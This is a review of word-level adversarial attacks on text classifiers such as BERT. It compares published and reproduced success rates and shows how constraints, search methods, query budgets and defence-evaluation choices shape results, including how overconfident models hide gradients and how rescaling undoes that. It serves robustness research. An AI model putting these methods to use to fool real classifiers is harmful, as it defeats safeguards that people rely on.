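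Not every mismatch between paper and code matters. Jin and colleagues describe measuring each word's importance by deleting it, but a GitHub user pointed out that their TextFooler code replaces the word with a placeholder for unknown words. The reply was that a test of both methods had shown no obvious difference. Another GitHub user asked whether the similarity threshold had been fixed since TextAttack's developers reported the problem. Fixing it would create a new problem, because results from before and after the fix would carry the same name but come from different attacks.

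### Published and reproduced success rates

In an appendix to the *TextAttack* paper, Morris and colleagues compare their own versions of five attacks with the published results. For 18 combinations of attack, victim type and data set, both figures exist. The two agree to within five percentage points in ten cases and differ by more than nine in seven. These are some of them, including the largest gaps:

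| Attack | Victim and data | Published | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| BAE | LSTM, IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, AG News | 72.5% | 83.4% |
| PSO | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |

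The reproduced figures are higher than the originals in 14 of the 18 cases and lower in only three, whereas we would expect them to be lower if the original researchers had exaggerated. The comparison suggests instead that readers can't predict an attack's success rate from its name, even roughly.

Morris and colleagues explain some of the gaps. For GeneticAttack, they ran a faster version with stricter language checks, so they expected it to succeed less often. For PSO, which searches with a swarm of candidate texts, they merged three synonym lists that the original researchers had kept separate, which gave the attack more words to choose from. They describe the effect as slight, though the gap on SNLI is 13 points. For BAE, they note that their LSTM was trained on different word vectors and was easier to fool. This difference in the LSTM can't explain the 13-point gap against BERT, and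 they don't explain TextFooler's perfect score on IMDB.

The IMDB figures also come from only 100 reviews, compared with 1,000 texts for the other data sets, because some attacks would have taken more than four days on 1,000 reviews. A success rate of 73% on 100 texts has a margin of error of about nine points. The 24-point gap for GeneticAttack is too large to be chance, but a five-point gap on this data set could easily be. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) lists success rates for the genetic attack of 38.2% from its own 170 texts, 42.9% from a reference and 46.7% from TextAttack. With samples of this size, the first and last could differ by chance alone.

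The reported share of words changed also varies between papers. For TextFooler against BERT on SNLI, Jin and colleagues report 18.5%, while Morris and colleagues report 7.2%. The most likely reason is that they divide by different word counts. The attack edits only the second sentence of each pair, which has about eight words, and 18.5% of eight is about 1.5 words. Those 1.5 words are 7.2% of about 21, which is roughly the length of both sentences together.

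### Different data behind the same label

Three groups have measured TextFooler's success rate against BERT on 1,000 AG News items. Jin and colleagues' figures give 86.7%, Hauser and colleagues got 85.0%, and Morris and colleagues got 79.5%. Chance accounts for two or three points either way in each figure, so it is unlikely to explain the whole spread. The last two groups used the same software library but attacked different copies of BERT. Hauser and colleagues trained their own on the news items, while Morris and colleagues took one from the library. A new attack with a success rate of 83% on AG News would score higher than TextFooler by one of these figures and lower by the other two.

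Papers also use different versions of a data set under the same name. Hauser and colleagues used only Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, whereas the reviews in Jin and colleagues' experiments averaged 152 words. Jin and colleagues also report one result inconsistently, with BERT's accuracy on Yelp falling from 97.0% to 6.6% in their table and from 95.6% to 6.8% in their text.

Papers can also define the success rate differently. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successful attacks by the size of the whole test set, including texts that the victim misclassified before the attack. By that formula, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR is 74.5%, compared with 86.6% when those texts are excluded. The formula also makes weak models look more robust, because the success rate can't exceed the victim's original accuracy. If a victim classifies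 70% of texts correctly, an attack that succeeds on every one of them scores only 70%.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely on TextAttack's ready-made attacks, mostly to test defences. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS from the library, which it concedes has limited support for newer methods. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a detector for altered texts, describes four attacks from 2019 and 2020, including TextFooler, as state of the art. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing these attacks directly, because their constraints differ, but testing several defences against one attack is a reasonable use of the library. Unless researchers change the settings, however, each such test inherits the drift and the exemption for short texts.

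Copied baseline results also still appear in recent work. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an attack by rewarding it whenever it lowers the victim's confidence in the right answer. They compare it with TextFooler on SNLI and on the two halves of MNLI, reporting after-attack accuracy, query count, sentence similarity and share of words changed for each. All 12 TextFooler figures are identical to those that Jin and colleagues published in 2019. A fresh run on a newly trained BERT would be very unlikely to reproduce every one of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that their comparisons with attacks that see only the victim's label and make 1,000 queries are unequal, but they give no such warning about TextFooler.

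The two attacks follow very different rules. TextFooler may only swap a word for a neighbour with the same part of speech, and the result must pass the sentence check. The new attack may change up to three tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its developers acknowledge that it has no grammar check. In their own example, it changes the full stop after "people" to a "g", so the sentence ends in "peopleg". The attack's training can include a reward for staying close to the original meaning, but the final settings give that reward a weight of zero. The evaluation uses automatic measures and no human judges.

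The new attack's reported percentage of words changed on SNLI looks much better than it should. It is 5.1%, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. Yet changing one word in an eight-word sentence already changes 12.5% of it, so the 5.1% is almost certainly a share of the words in both sentences of an SNLI pair, while the 18.5%, copied from Jin and colleagues, appears to be a share of the words in only one.

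*RL-ATTACK* also contains a fairer comparison, between the trained attack and an untrained copy under the same rules. On the half of MNLI whose genres match the training data, BERT's after-attack accuracy is 9.6% for TextFooler, 3.0% for the untrained copy and 0.9% for the trained attack. Training therefore accounts for 2.1 of the 8.7 points by which the new attack appears to beat TextFooler, and the untrained copy already achieves the other 6.6. On SNLI, the untrained copy did worse than TextFooler (5.7% against 4.0%), so looser rules don't explain everything. But the trained attack's lead over TextFooler there is only two points, and it relies on a number from another group's experiment.

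## Re-running attacks under equal conditions

Several research groups have re-run attacks, changing one part at a time, to find out why published success rates differ. In their experiments, tighter constraints often lower the success rate by 70 percentage points or more. The gain from a better search method ranges from a few points to many, depending on how large a search space the constraints leave.

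### TextFooler with stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's greedy search and its source of replacement words but tightened its checks. They call the result TFAdjusted, and it differs from TextFooler in three ways:

- The minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which narrows the largest permitted angle from 60 to 26 degrees.
- The minimum cosine similarity between sentence vectors rises to 0.98, or an angle of about 11 degrees. The vectors also come from a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences mean the same, so this number isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's.
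- LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, rejects any change that adds an error.

Both thresholds come from human ratings. Morris and colleagues chose the word threshold of 0.9 after people rated whether swapping one word for another usually preserves a sentence's meaning. They then generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

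The table shows success rates against BERT for TextFooler, for TFAdjusted, and for TFAdjusted with one of its three checks removed.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
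| without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The drop from the first row to the second is between 71 and 88 points. However, part of the first row seems to come from Jin and colleagues' published results rather than a re-run. Its figures for the three sets of reviews match, to the decimal, those implied by the published accuracies. On Yelp, for example, (97.0 − 6.6) / 97.0 is 93.2%. These figures therefore probably describe a different copy of BERT from the one that TFAdjusted attacked. The difference between copies can't explain the drop, because Morris and colleagues also ran both attacks themselves on MR and found a slightly larger gap. TextFooler scored 91.1% there and TFAdjusted scored 10.6%.

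The word threshold matters most. Without it, the attack succeeds on at least half the texts in every data set, even though the strict sentence threshold still applies. On IMDB it then does as well as TextFooler, probably because a few changed words barely change the vector of a long review. Removing the grammar checker raises the success rate by less than two points. The word threshold may already exclude most replacements that would break the grammar, but the checker also misses many wrong verb forms, as Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*.

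The drop doesn't depend on these exact thresholds, because most of TextFooler's successes disappear well before the word threshold reaches 0.9. Hauser and colleagues raised the thresholds in steps, using TextFooler's usual sentence encoder and comparing each altered text with the original. With a minimum similarity of 0.7 for words and 0.90 for sentences, the attack succeeded on 11.6% of AG News items and 25.2% of short Yelp reviews. Raising the word minimum to 0.8 lowered these figures to 7.5% and 11.1%.

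### Swapping the search methods

TextFooler's published lead over GeneticAttack could have come from its search or from its looser constraints. GeneticAttack limits the distance between two word vectors, while TextFooler limits the angle. For vectors u and v of length 1, these are the same kind of rule, because

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Morris and colleagues put GeneticAttack's minimum cosine at 0.75 and TextFooler's at 0.5. GeneticAttack can therefore use replacements up to a distance of 0.71, and TextFooler up to a distance of 1.

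To separate the two explanations, they attacked BERT on 1,000 MR texts with each search under each of two sets of constraints.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

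GeneticAttack's search has the higher success rate under both sets of constraints, which reverses the ranking that Jin and colleagues published. The 1.4-point gap under the strict constraints could be chance, but the 3.9-point gap under the loose ones probably isn't. Both gaps are tiny compared with the difference of about 80 points between the two sets of constraints.

TextFooler's search still has a large practical advantage because it uses about a fortieth of the queries under the loose constraints and less than a hundredth under the strict ones. An attacker who pays for each query, or who might attract attention by sending thousands of similar texts, would probably accept a success rate four points lower in exchange.

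The experiment covers only one data set and leaves out GeneticAttack's own constraints, so it doesn't recreate the published comparison exactly. However, a larger benchmark by Yoo and colleagues supports its result. They tested both searches in 15 combinations of victim, data set and search space, and GeneticAttack's search had the higher success rate in 14. The exception was BERT on Yelp with replacement words from HowNet, where TextFooler's search had a success rate of 91.9% and GeneticAttack's had 89.3%.

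### Ten search methods in three search spaces

The benchmark keeps the search space fixed while the search method varies. It tests attacks against BERT and an LSTM on texts from Yelp and MR, and against BERT alone on SNLI. Yoo and colleagues also fixed a flaw in two of the original attack programs, which could combine permitted texts into a new one without checking it against the constraints.

All three search spaces require a replacement with the same part of speech. They differ in where the words come from and in the other checks:

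- The embedding space uses neighbours from counter-fitted word vectors, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for words. The whole text must also reach 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's vectors.
- The HowNet space takes words from a knowledge base that breaks meanings down into basic units. It has the same BERTScore minimum but no word threshold.
- The WordNet space takes synonyms from a large dictionary database. It requires a sentence-encoder similarity of 0.9 on the angular scale, or 18 degrees, and also has no word threshold.

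Yoo and colleagues left out the word threshold for HowNet and WordNet partly because some words in these sources may have no vector. They also assumed that synonyms from a curated source would be close in meaning. This assumption is doubtful for WordNet, since Chiang and Lee later found that most of the replacements one attack took from it were synonyms for a different sense of the original word.

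The search methods fall into four families. Greedy search tries every permitted replacement at every position, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best four or eight texts at each step. Ranking methods, such as TextFooler's, go through the words once in order of importance. Depending on the version, they measure a word's importance by deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder, applying the formula from PWWS or computing the model's gradient, which requires access to the model's internals. A fifth version uses a random order as a control. PSO, like GeneticAttack's search, improves a population of texts over several rounds.

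These are the success rates against BERT on MR, with the average number of queries in the HowNet space:

| Search method | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet | Queries (HowNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% | 214 |
| Beam, 4 texts | 21.4% | 80.6% | 64.6% | 392 |
| Beam, 8 texts | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% | 632 |
| Ranking by placeholder | 17.8% | 53.6% | 55.6% | 58 |
| Ranking by deletion (TextFooler) | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 59 |
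| Ranking by PWWS formula | 21.0% | 73.6% | 58.2% | 205 |
| Ranking by gradient | 19.8% | 56.6% | 53.4% | 46 |
| Random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 49 |
| GeneticAttack | 21.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% | 1,670 |
| PSO | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% | 2,039 |

Greedy search scores 20.6%, 78.6% or 59.4%, depending only on the search space. In the embedding space, all ten search methods score between 17.0% and 21.8%. A weak search in the HowNet space therefore looks more than twice as strong as the best search in the embedding space. The choice of method matters more in the other two spaces, where scores differ by up to 12 points (WordNet) and 34 points (HowNet).

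Suppose a new paper introduces beam search with a width of eight and HowNet word substitutions, and compares the result with TextFooler's search in the embedding space. It would report a rise in success rate from 17.0% to 81.2%, or 64.2 points. Changing the search space first raises the rate to 53.6%, and the better search then adds 27.6 points. Changing the search first adds only 4.8 points, and the new space then adds 59.4. The search's share of the gain depends on the order of the changes, so researchers can't determine it from a single before-and-after comparison. They would need to report all four combinations of search method and search space.

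Yoo and colleagues credit the earlier PWWS and PSO papers with comparing search methods in the same search space, though against only a few alternatives. The PSO paper, *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), treats the choice of replacement words and the search as separate steps and introduces a new method for each.

Over the whole benchmark, PSO and beam search with eight texts had the highest success rates. PSO's was on average only 1.2 points higher, and it needed about six times as many queries, even excluding one extreme case that would raise the ratio further. GeneticAttack's search, which beats TextFooler's, is also a poor choice when the attacker could use beam search. It used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one.

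### Query budgets and limits on changed words

The number of queries a search needs depends on the length of the text. If a text has W words with T possible replacements each, a ranking method needs at most about W × T queries. Greedy search tests every position again after each change, which can take W² × T queries, and beam search multiplies this by the number of texts it keeps. The difference is small for a sentence but large for a Yelp review. In the embedding space, TextFooler's ranking succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews and took 189 queries per successful attack. Beam search with eight texts succeeded on 42.7% and took 5,546 queries per successful attack.

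Yoo and colleagues also recorded success rates under budgets of up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both sets of reviews, ranking methods led at first, but greedy and beam search later overtook them, while GeneticAttack's search and PSO lagged behind. At the smallest budgets, a random order beat ranking by deletion, because deletion uses one query per word before it changes anything. On SNLI, where the texts are short, the ranking often wasn't worth those initial queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranking method for anything longer than a few sentences.

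The query budget can also reverse the ranking of two well-known attacks. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran TextFooler and TextBugger against BERT on MR. With 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 13.7% of the texts and TextBugger on 32.6%. With 100 queries the figures were 51.9% and 58.9%, and with 150 they were 73.2% and 63.3%. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either attack as the stronger one, depending on the budget they chose.

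Guo and colleagues also compare five attacks that use only the victim's predicted label. All five start by replacing random words until the label changes, filtering replacements by part of speech but setting no minimum sentence similarity. This shared step gives them the same success rate, already 90.7% at 50 queries, so Guo and colleagues compare how well they repair the text afterwards. Within 50 queries, their own attack reduced the share of changed words to 14.0%, compared with 21.6% to 31.0% for the other four. This is a cleaner comparison than one between success rates, but the 90.7% results from loose rules. The same procedure succeeded on 71.7% of MR texts against a GPT-4o model, where even the best attack tested left about a fifth of the words changed.

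Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, responded to Yoo and colleagues' criticism by testing their new ranking method in the search space of each attack they compared it with, including TextFooler, GeneticAttack, PSO and PWWS. The method saves queries by grouping similar candidate texts and submitting only one from each group to the victim model. On average, it needed 75% fewer queries, and its success rate fell by less than two points. But it also uses a second model, trained on a similar data set, to estimate which words matter. The query count excludes this extra help, which the older attacks don't have.

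Limiting the number of changed words has an even larger effect than many query budgets. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), greedy search with WordNet replacements succeeded on 99% of IMDB reviews with no limit, 27% with a limit of five words, and 18% with a limit of three. A search that narrows down the important words by repeatedly splitting the text succeeded on 98% with no limit and 13% with the three-word limit. Under the three-word limit, it used 48 queries, compared with 238 for greedy search. Greedy search has the higher success rate, but the other method may suit an attacker with a small query budget.

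Such a limit also helps explain a conflict over TextFooler's ranking. The ranking seemed essential when Jin and colleagues tested it against a random order, yet in Yoo and colleagues' table, a random order did slightly better in the embedding space. Jin and colleagues had kept the share of changed words the same, so the random version had to stop when it reached that share. Yoo and colleagues let it continue through the whole text. The ranking helps TextFooler reach the important words sooner, but a random order often finds them too when it can continue without a limit.

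### Random substitution

If search adds so little in the embedding space, an attack might not need it. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *Don't Search for a Search Method* while trying to adapt a successful image attack to text. Their method estimates the direction in which to move each word vector. It hardly improved on existing methods, so they tested much simpler attacks to find out why.

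Their random attack goes through the words in random order, inserts one random permitted replacement for each and keeps it unless it lowers the attack's score. A stronger version makes repeated passes until the label flips or it reaches a maximum number of tries. It may change the same word more than once, which the other methods may not, so the conditions slightly favour it. Berger and colleagues ran these attacks against BERT with Yoo and colleagues' embedding-space constraints, with the thresholds lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, and with no constraints beyond taking words from the 50 nearest neighbours. These are the results on MR:

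| Method | Thresholds of 0.9 | Thresholds of 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one pass | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Random, repeated tries | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% |
| Ranking by deletion (TextFooler) | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Beam, 8 texts | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100.0% |

In the strict setting, PSO did best, at 22.0%, but it needed about 2,456 queries. Random substitution with repeated tries reached 17.3% with about 15. Part of the remaining gap may be noise, since GeneticAttack's search scores 19.4% in this paper and 21.8% in Yoo and colleagues' table, under constraints that are meant to be the same.

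Berger and colleagues explain the strict results by counting neighbours. At a threshold of 0.9, the average word in the 65,713-word counter-fitted embedding has only 0.72 neighbours that can replace it, and the checks on grammar and the whole text then remove some of these. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so about 73% of the vocabulary has none. A sentence with three replaceable words and three choices for each has only 63 altered versions, few enough that almost any method can find the ones that work.

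With no constraints, search adds little to the success rate because so many altered texts fool the model that random tries soon find one. Search still reduces the number of words changed. Beam search changed 8.9% of the words, compared with 37.5% for repeated random tries.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's victim models are too easy to fool and its constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Their appendix results at a threshold of 0.7 suggest a partial remedy. At that threshold, beam search beats repeated random tries by 26 points on MR, compared with 4.5 points in the strict setting and 1.3 with no constraints. On SNLI, the lead at 0.7 is only six points. Researchers could therefore compare search methods at intermediate thresholds, preferably on texts longer than an SNLI sentence. But they can't use the 0.7 setting to measure how often an attack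 succeeds with acceptable text, because it may also admit many bad replacements.

### Sturdier models or fewer permitted texts

Morris and colleagues interpret the low success rates of TFAdjusted as evidence that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks when the altered text has to keep its meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues go further and conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. The success rates could also be low because the stricter constraints removed good replacements along with bad ones, leaving the attack too few to try.

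Morris and colleagues' examples give some evidence for each view. In ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, TextFooler fooled BERT nine times and TFAdjusted once. Some of the eight lost successes should not have counted, since TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough". But another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. Hauser and colleagues raise the same objection, because people in their own survey accepted some replacements that scored below Morris and colleagues' thresholds.

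The query counts suggest that TFAdjusted had few replacements to try. On MR it made 27 queries per text. Ranking the words takes about one query per word, and the average MR text has 20 words, so only about seven queries remained for testing replacements. Under TextFooler's own constraints, about 57 remained. If a text has no permitted replacement, the attack fails and the model appears more robust, even though the attack never gave it an altered text. Suppose that 60 of 100 reviews have at least one permitted replacement and the attack fools the model on 12 of them. The reported success rate is 12%, but the rate among reviews the attack could alter is 20%.

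The model also does not look especially sturdy on the remaining texts. Berger and colleagues call the victim models "very brittle", because swapping in one of about three very similar words is often enough to flip the label. Their single random pass succeeded on 11.5% of MR texts with about five queries per text. However, some of these texts may have been hard to classify even before the attack. In Morris and colleagues' ten examples, TFAdjusted succeeded only on the review that BERT had classified with the least confidence, at 61%. BERT was more than 99% confident about eight of the other nine.

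Chiang and Lee found that a higher threshold also tends to keep inflected forms of the original word ahead of true synonyms. One of TFAdjusted's successes, for example, changed "skip the film" to "skip the films". BERT's error there is real, but it is little evidence of how the model handles synonyms. Once researchers fix the faults in current attacks, Chiang and Lee write, they may find that no real synonym attacks exist, or that such attacks exist but have yet to be discovered.

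A better check might keep more of the good replacements than a higher threshold does. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) also reject many reported successes, discarding up to 70% because they fail to preserve meaning. But they trained a replacement sentence encoder too, and report that it raised what they call the real attack success rate by a factor of 1.2 to 5.1. If that result holds for attacks such as TFAdjusted, part of the 70-point drop comes from crude similarity scores, and better scores would reduce the drop.

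TextFooler's high success rates clearly depend on its loose constraints, since they fall sharply when only those constraints are tightened. But TFAdjusted's success rate of 5% to 15% depends on how many neighbours a word has in one embedding, so it doesn't measure how often a good synonym can fool BERT. A larger supply of acceptable replacements could raise the rate without any change to the model. The rate also covers only synonym attacks, and a model that resists them may still fail on misspellings or paraphrases.

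## Re-testing defences that appeared to work

The experiments above changed the attack and left the victim model alone. Researchers studying defences instead change the model, or how it learns, and credit the defence if attacks then succeed less often. Fewer successes can mean that fewer altered texts fool the model, but they can also come from a lucky training run, a defence built on the attacker's own list of synonyms, or a search that can no longer find the texts that still fool the model.

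### One training run or several

The simplest defence is adversarial training. Researchers attack the training data, add the altered texts to the training set under their original labels, and train the model again. Jin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, using the altered MR and SNLI texts that had fooled BERT. They then attacked the retrained BERT with TextFooler. Its accuracy under attack had risen from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

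Morris and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MR with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training texts. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training texts, and the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues trained five models on the original data and five on each enlarged set, then attacked all 15. On average, neither set of examples changed robustness significantly, as Alzantot and colleagues had also reported. But robustness varied a lot between seeds, and even between successive passes through the same training data. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model per training set and happened to see an increase.

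A large test set does not protect against this. The 7.2-point gain on MR exceeds its margin of error, which is about three points with 1,000 test texts, but that margin covers only the choice of test texts, not the variation from training both models again. Suppose that after-attack accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of five points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points, so two runs of the same training procedure would differ by 7.2 points or more about 31% of the time. With five runs of each model, the averages would differ by that much only about 2% of the time.

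Adversarial training can still work. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained each model three times and, before each round of adversarial training, attacked the current version to generate new examples. This cut the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 70%. It also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO in all but five comparisons, although none of these attacks had supplied training examples. The second result is more useful because, as Yoo and Qi point out, most earlier papers, including Jin and colleagues', had tested adversarial training only against the attack that produced the examples, where an improvement is hardly surprising.

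### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Papers on defences also use different attack settings, so their results are no easier to compare than those of attack papers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten published defences and one of their own on BERT. They gave TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack the same limits:

- at most 50 candidate replacements per word
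- a minimum sentence-encoder similarity of 0.84
- changes to at most 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review
- at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review

They chose 50 candidates because using more barely lowered BERT's accuracy further. The table shows the accuracy of some of the defences after TextFooler attacks, measured on 1,000 texts per data set.

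| Defence | Method | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | adds adversarial examples to the training set | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | trains on small, harmful shifts of the word vectors | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| DNE | trains on mixtures of a word's vector and its synonyms' vectors | 28.7% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | trains on the most harmful such mixtures | 28.2% | 19.4% |
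| SAFER | combines predictions for copies with random synonyms | 31.8% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | combines predictions for copies with random words hidden | 37.9% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | FreeLB with larger shifts | 51.5% | 45.3% |

Every defence helps, but the ranking depends on the dataset. Data augmentation, which Hauser and colleagues also use in a defence, comes second on AG News and last on IMDB. It also has an advantage in this comparison, since it can defend against an attack only after seeing examples from it.

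DNE did much worse than its original paper suggested it would. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reported that it consistently beat recent defences by a significant margin. In the shared test on AG News, it did worse than FreeLB, an older method designed mainly to improve performance on ordinary text. The DNE paper and the benchmark compared different sets of defences, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Three of DNE's five developers also worked on the benchmark, so the weaker result didn't come from a rival group.

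Much of the difference comes from the synonyms. The original experiments with DNE, ASCC and SAFER used the same synonym list for the defence as for the attack. Li and colleagues gave the attacker synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors and the defender synonyms from ordinary ones. They then measured what sharing the attacker's list was worth against TextFooler:

| Defence | After-attack accuracy with the attacker's list | With a separate list |
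|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Measured against the 19.1% for undefended BERT, each defence loses more than half of its gain, even though the separate list was similar to the attacker's. About 70% of its words also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the same synonyms. A real attacker can use any thesaurus, so the right-hand column is the better guide.

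The way a defence combines predictions matters even more. SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of each text (100 for AG News), then combine the results by averaging the model's scores or counting one vote per copy. Averaging gives SAFER the 31.8% after-attack accuracy in the table, while voting gives it 78.6%. For a version of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words, averaging gives 21.5% and voting gives 68.6%.

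Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the information the attack receives. Suppose a substitution lowers the model's confidence in "sports" from 99% to 80% on every copy. An average drops by 19 points, so TextFooler scores the substitution as useful. The vote stays at 100 to 0, so TextFooler detects no effect and abandons the word. Li and colleagues expect voting to help in practice too, but they recommend averaging for researchers who want to prove that a defence works, because the literature lacked effective attacks on voting systems.

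Li and colleagues' own defence, FreeLB++, needs the same scrutiny. They tuned it for this benchmark but ran the other defences with the settings from the original papers. PGD-K, a method similar to FreeLB, scored only 24.8% on AG News in the main comparison. When they removed the limit on its shifts, as they had done for FreeLB++, it reached 45.2%, ahead of every other published defence they compared. Much of FreeLB++'s lead therefore comes from a setting that other methods could also have used.

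### Extreme confidence

A single model can also hide information that an attack needs. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) suggested that this hardly mattered for text. It tested a training method that hides a network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, and found only a slight gain in robustness. The paper proposed that the attack used gradients only to rank words by importance, so their exact values made little difference.

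Hiding the information more thoroughly, however, can spoil the ranking itself, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed. A classifier first computes a raw score l for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

where the sum runs over all classes. T, the temperature, is normally 1. A much lower T pushes the probability of the leading class towards 1, and a much higher T makes all classes look almost equally likely. Neither changes which class has the highest score, so the model gives every text the same label as before.

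Suppose a negative review has three replaceable words, and each replacement narrows the gap between the "negative" and "positive" scores by 1.2. The table shows the probability of "negative", rounded to seven decimal places for the overconfident model.

| Text | Score gap | Ordinary model (T = 1) | Overconfident model (T = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1.0000000 |
| One replacement | 1.8 | 0.858 | 1.0000000 |
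| Two replacements | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.9999939 |
| Three replacements | −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.0000061 |

The text with three replacements fools both models, but TextFooler finds it only on the ordinary one. On the ordinary model, each replacement visibly lowers the model's confidence, so TextFooler keeps it. On the overconfident model, the first replacement appears to change nothing, so TextFooler discards it. It discards the other two for the same reason, so it never tries all three together and reports a failure.

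Rounding erases the information. In exact arithmetic, the first replacement would still lower the overconfident model's probability by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but programs commonly store such numbers to only about seven digits. Rounding also affects attacks that rank words by deleting them. Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for an ordinary model and an overconfident copy of it. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.29.

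An attacker who can see the raw scores can undo the effect by dividing them by a suitable number, which is 20 in the example. The attack then runs on the rescaled model, and any text that fools it also fools the original, because rescaling never changes a label. To find the number, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fitted the correct labels of a separate set of ordinary texts. These are their after-attack accuracies for DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MR under TextFooler:

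| Model | Attack without rescaling | Attack with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| The same model, made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Training on DeepWordBug examples | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The second row is the clearest example because its model differs from the first only in temperature. The model's apparent robustness triples, then disappears on re-testing.

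The same thing can happen by accident, as it did with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that had given promising results on images. Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step that makes every update to the model the same size. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, produced most of the apparent gain. Results could also vary widely between runs. For one version of DDi-AT, accuracy under the PWWS attack averaged 50.6%, with a spread of 21 points.

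The gains in the last two rows remain after rescaling, so they are probably genuine, but they are small. Training on examples from DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, raised after-attack accuracy by 17 points against DeepWordBug and by less than five against TextFooler. This supports Yoo and Qi's warning about testing a defence only on the attack used to train it.

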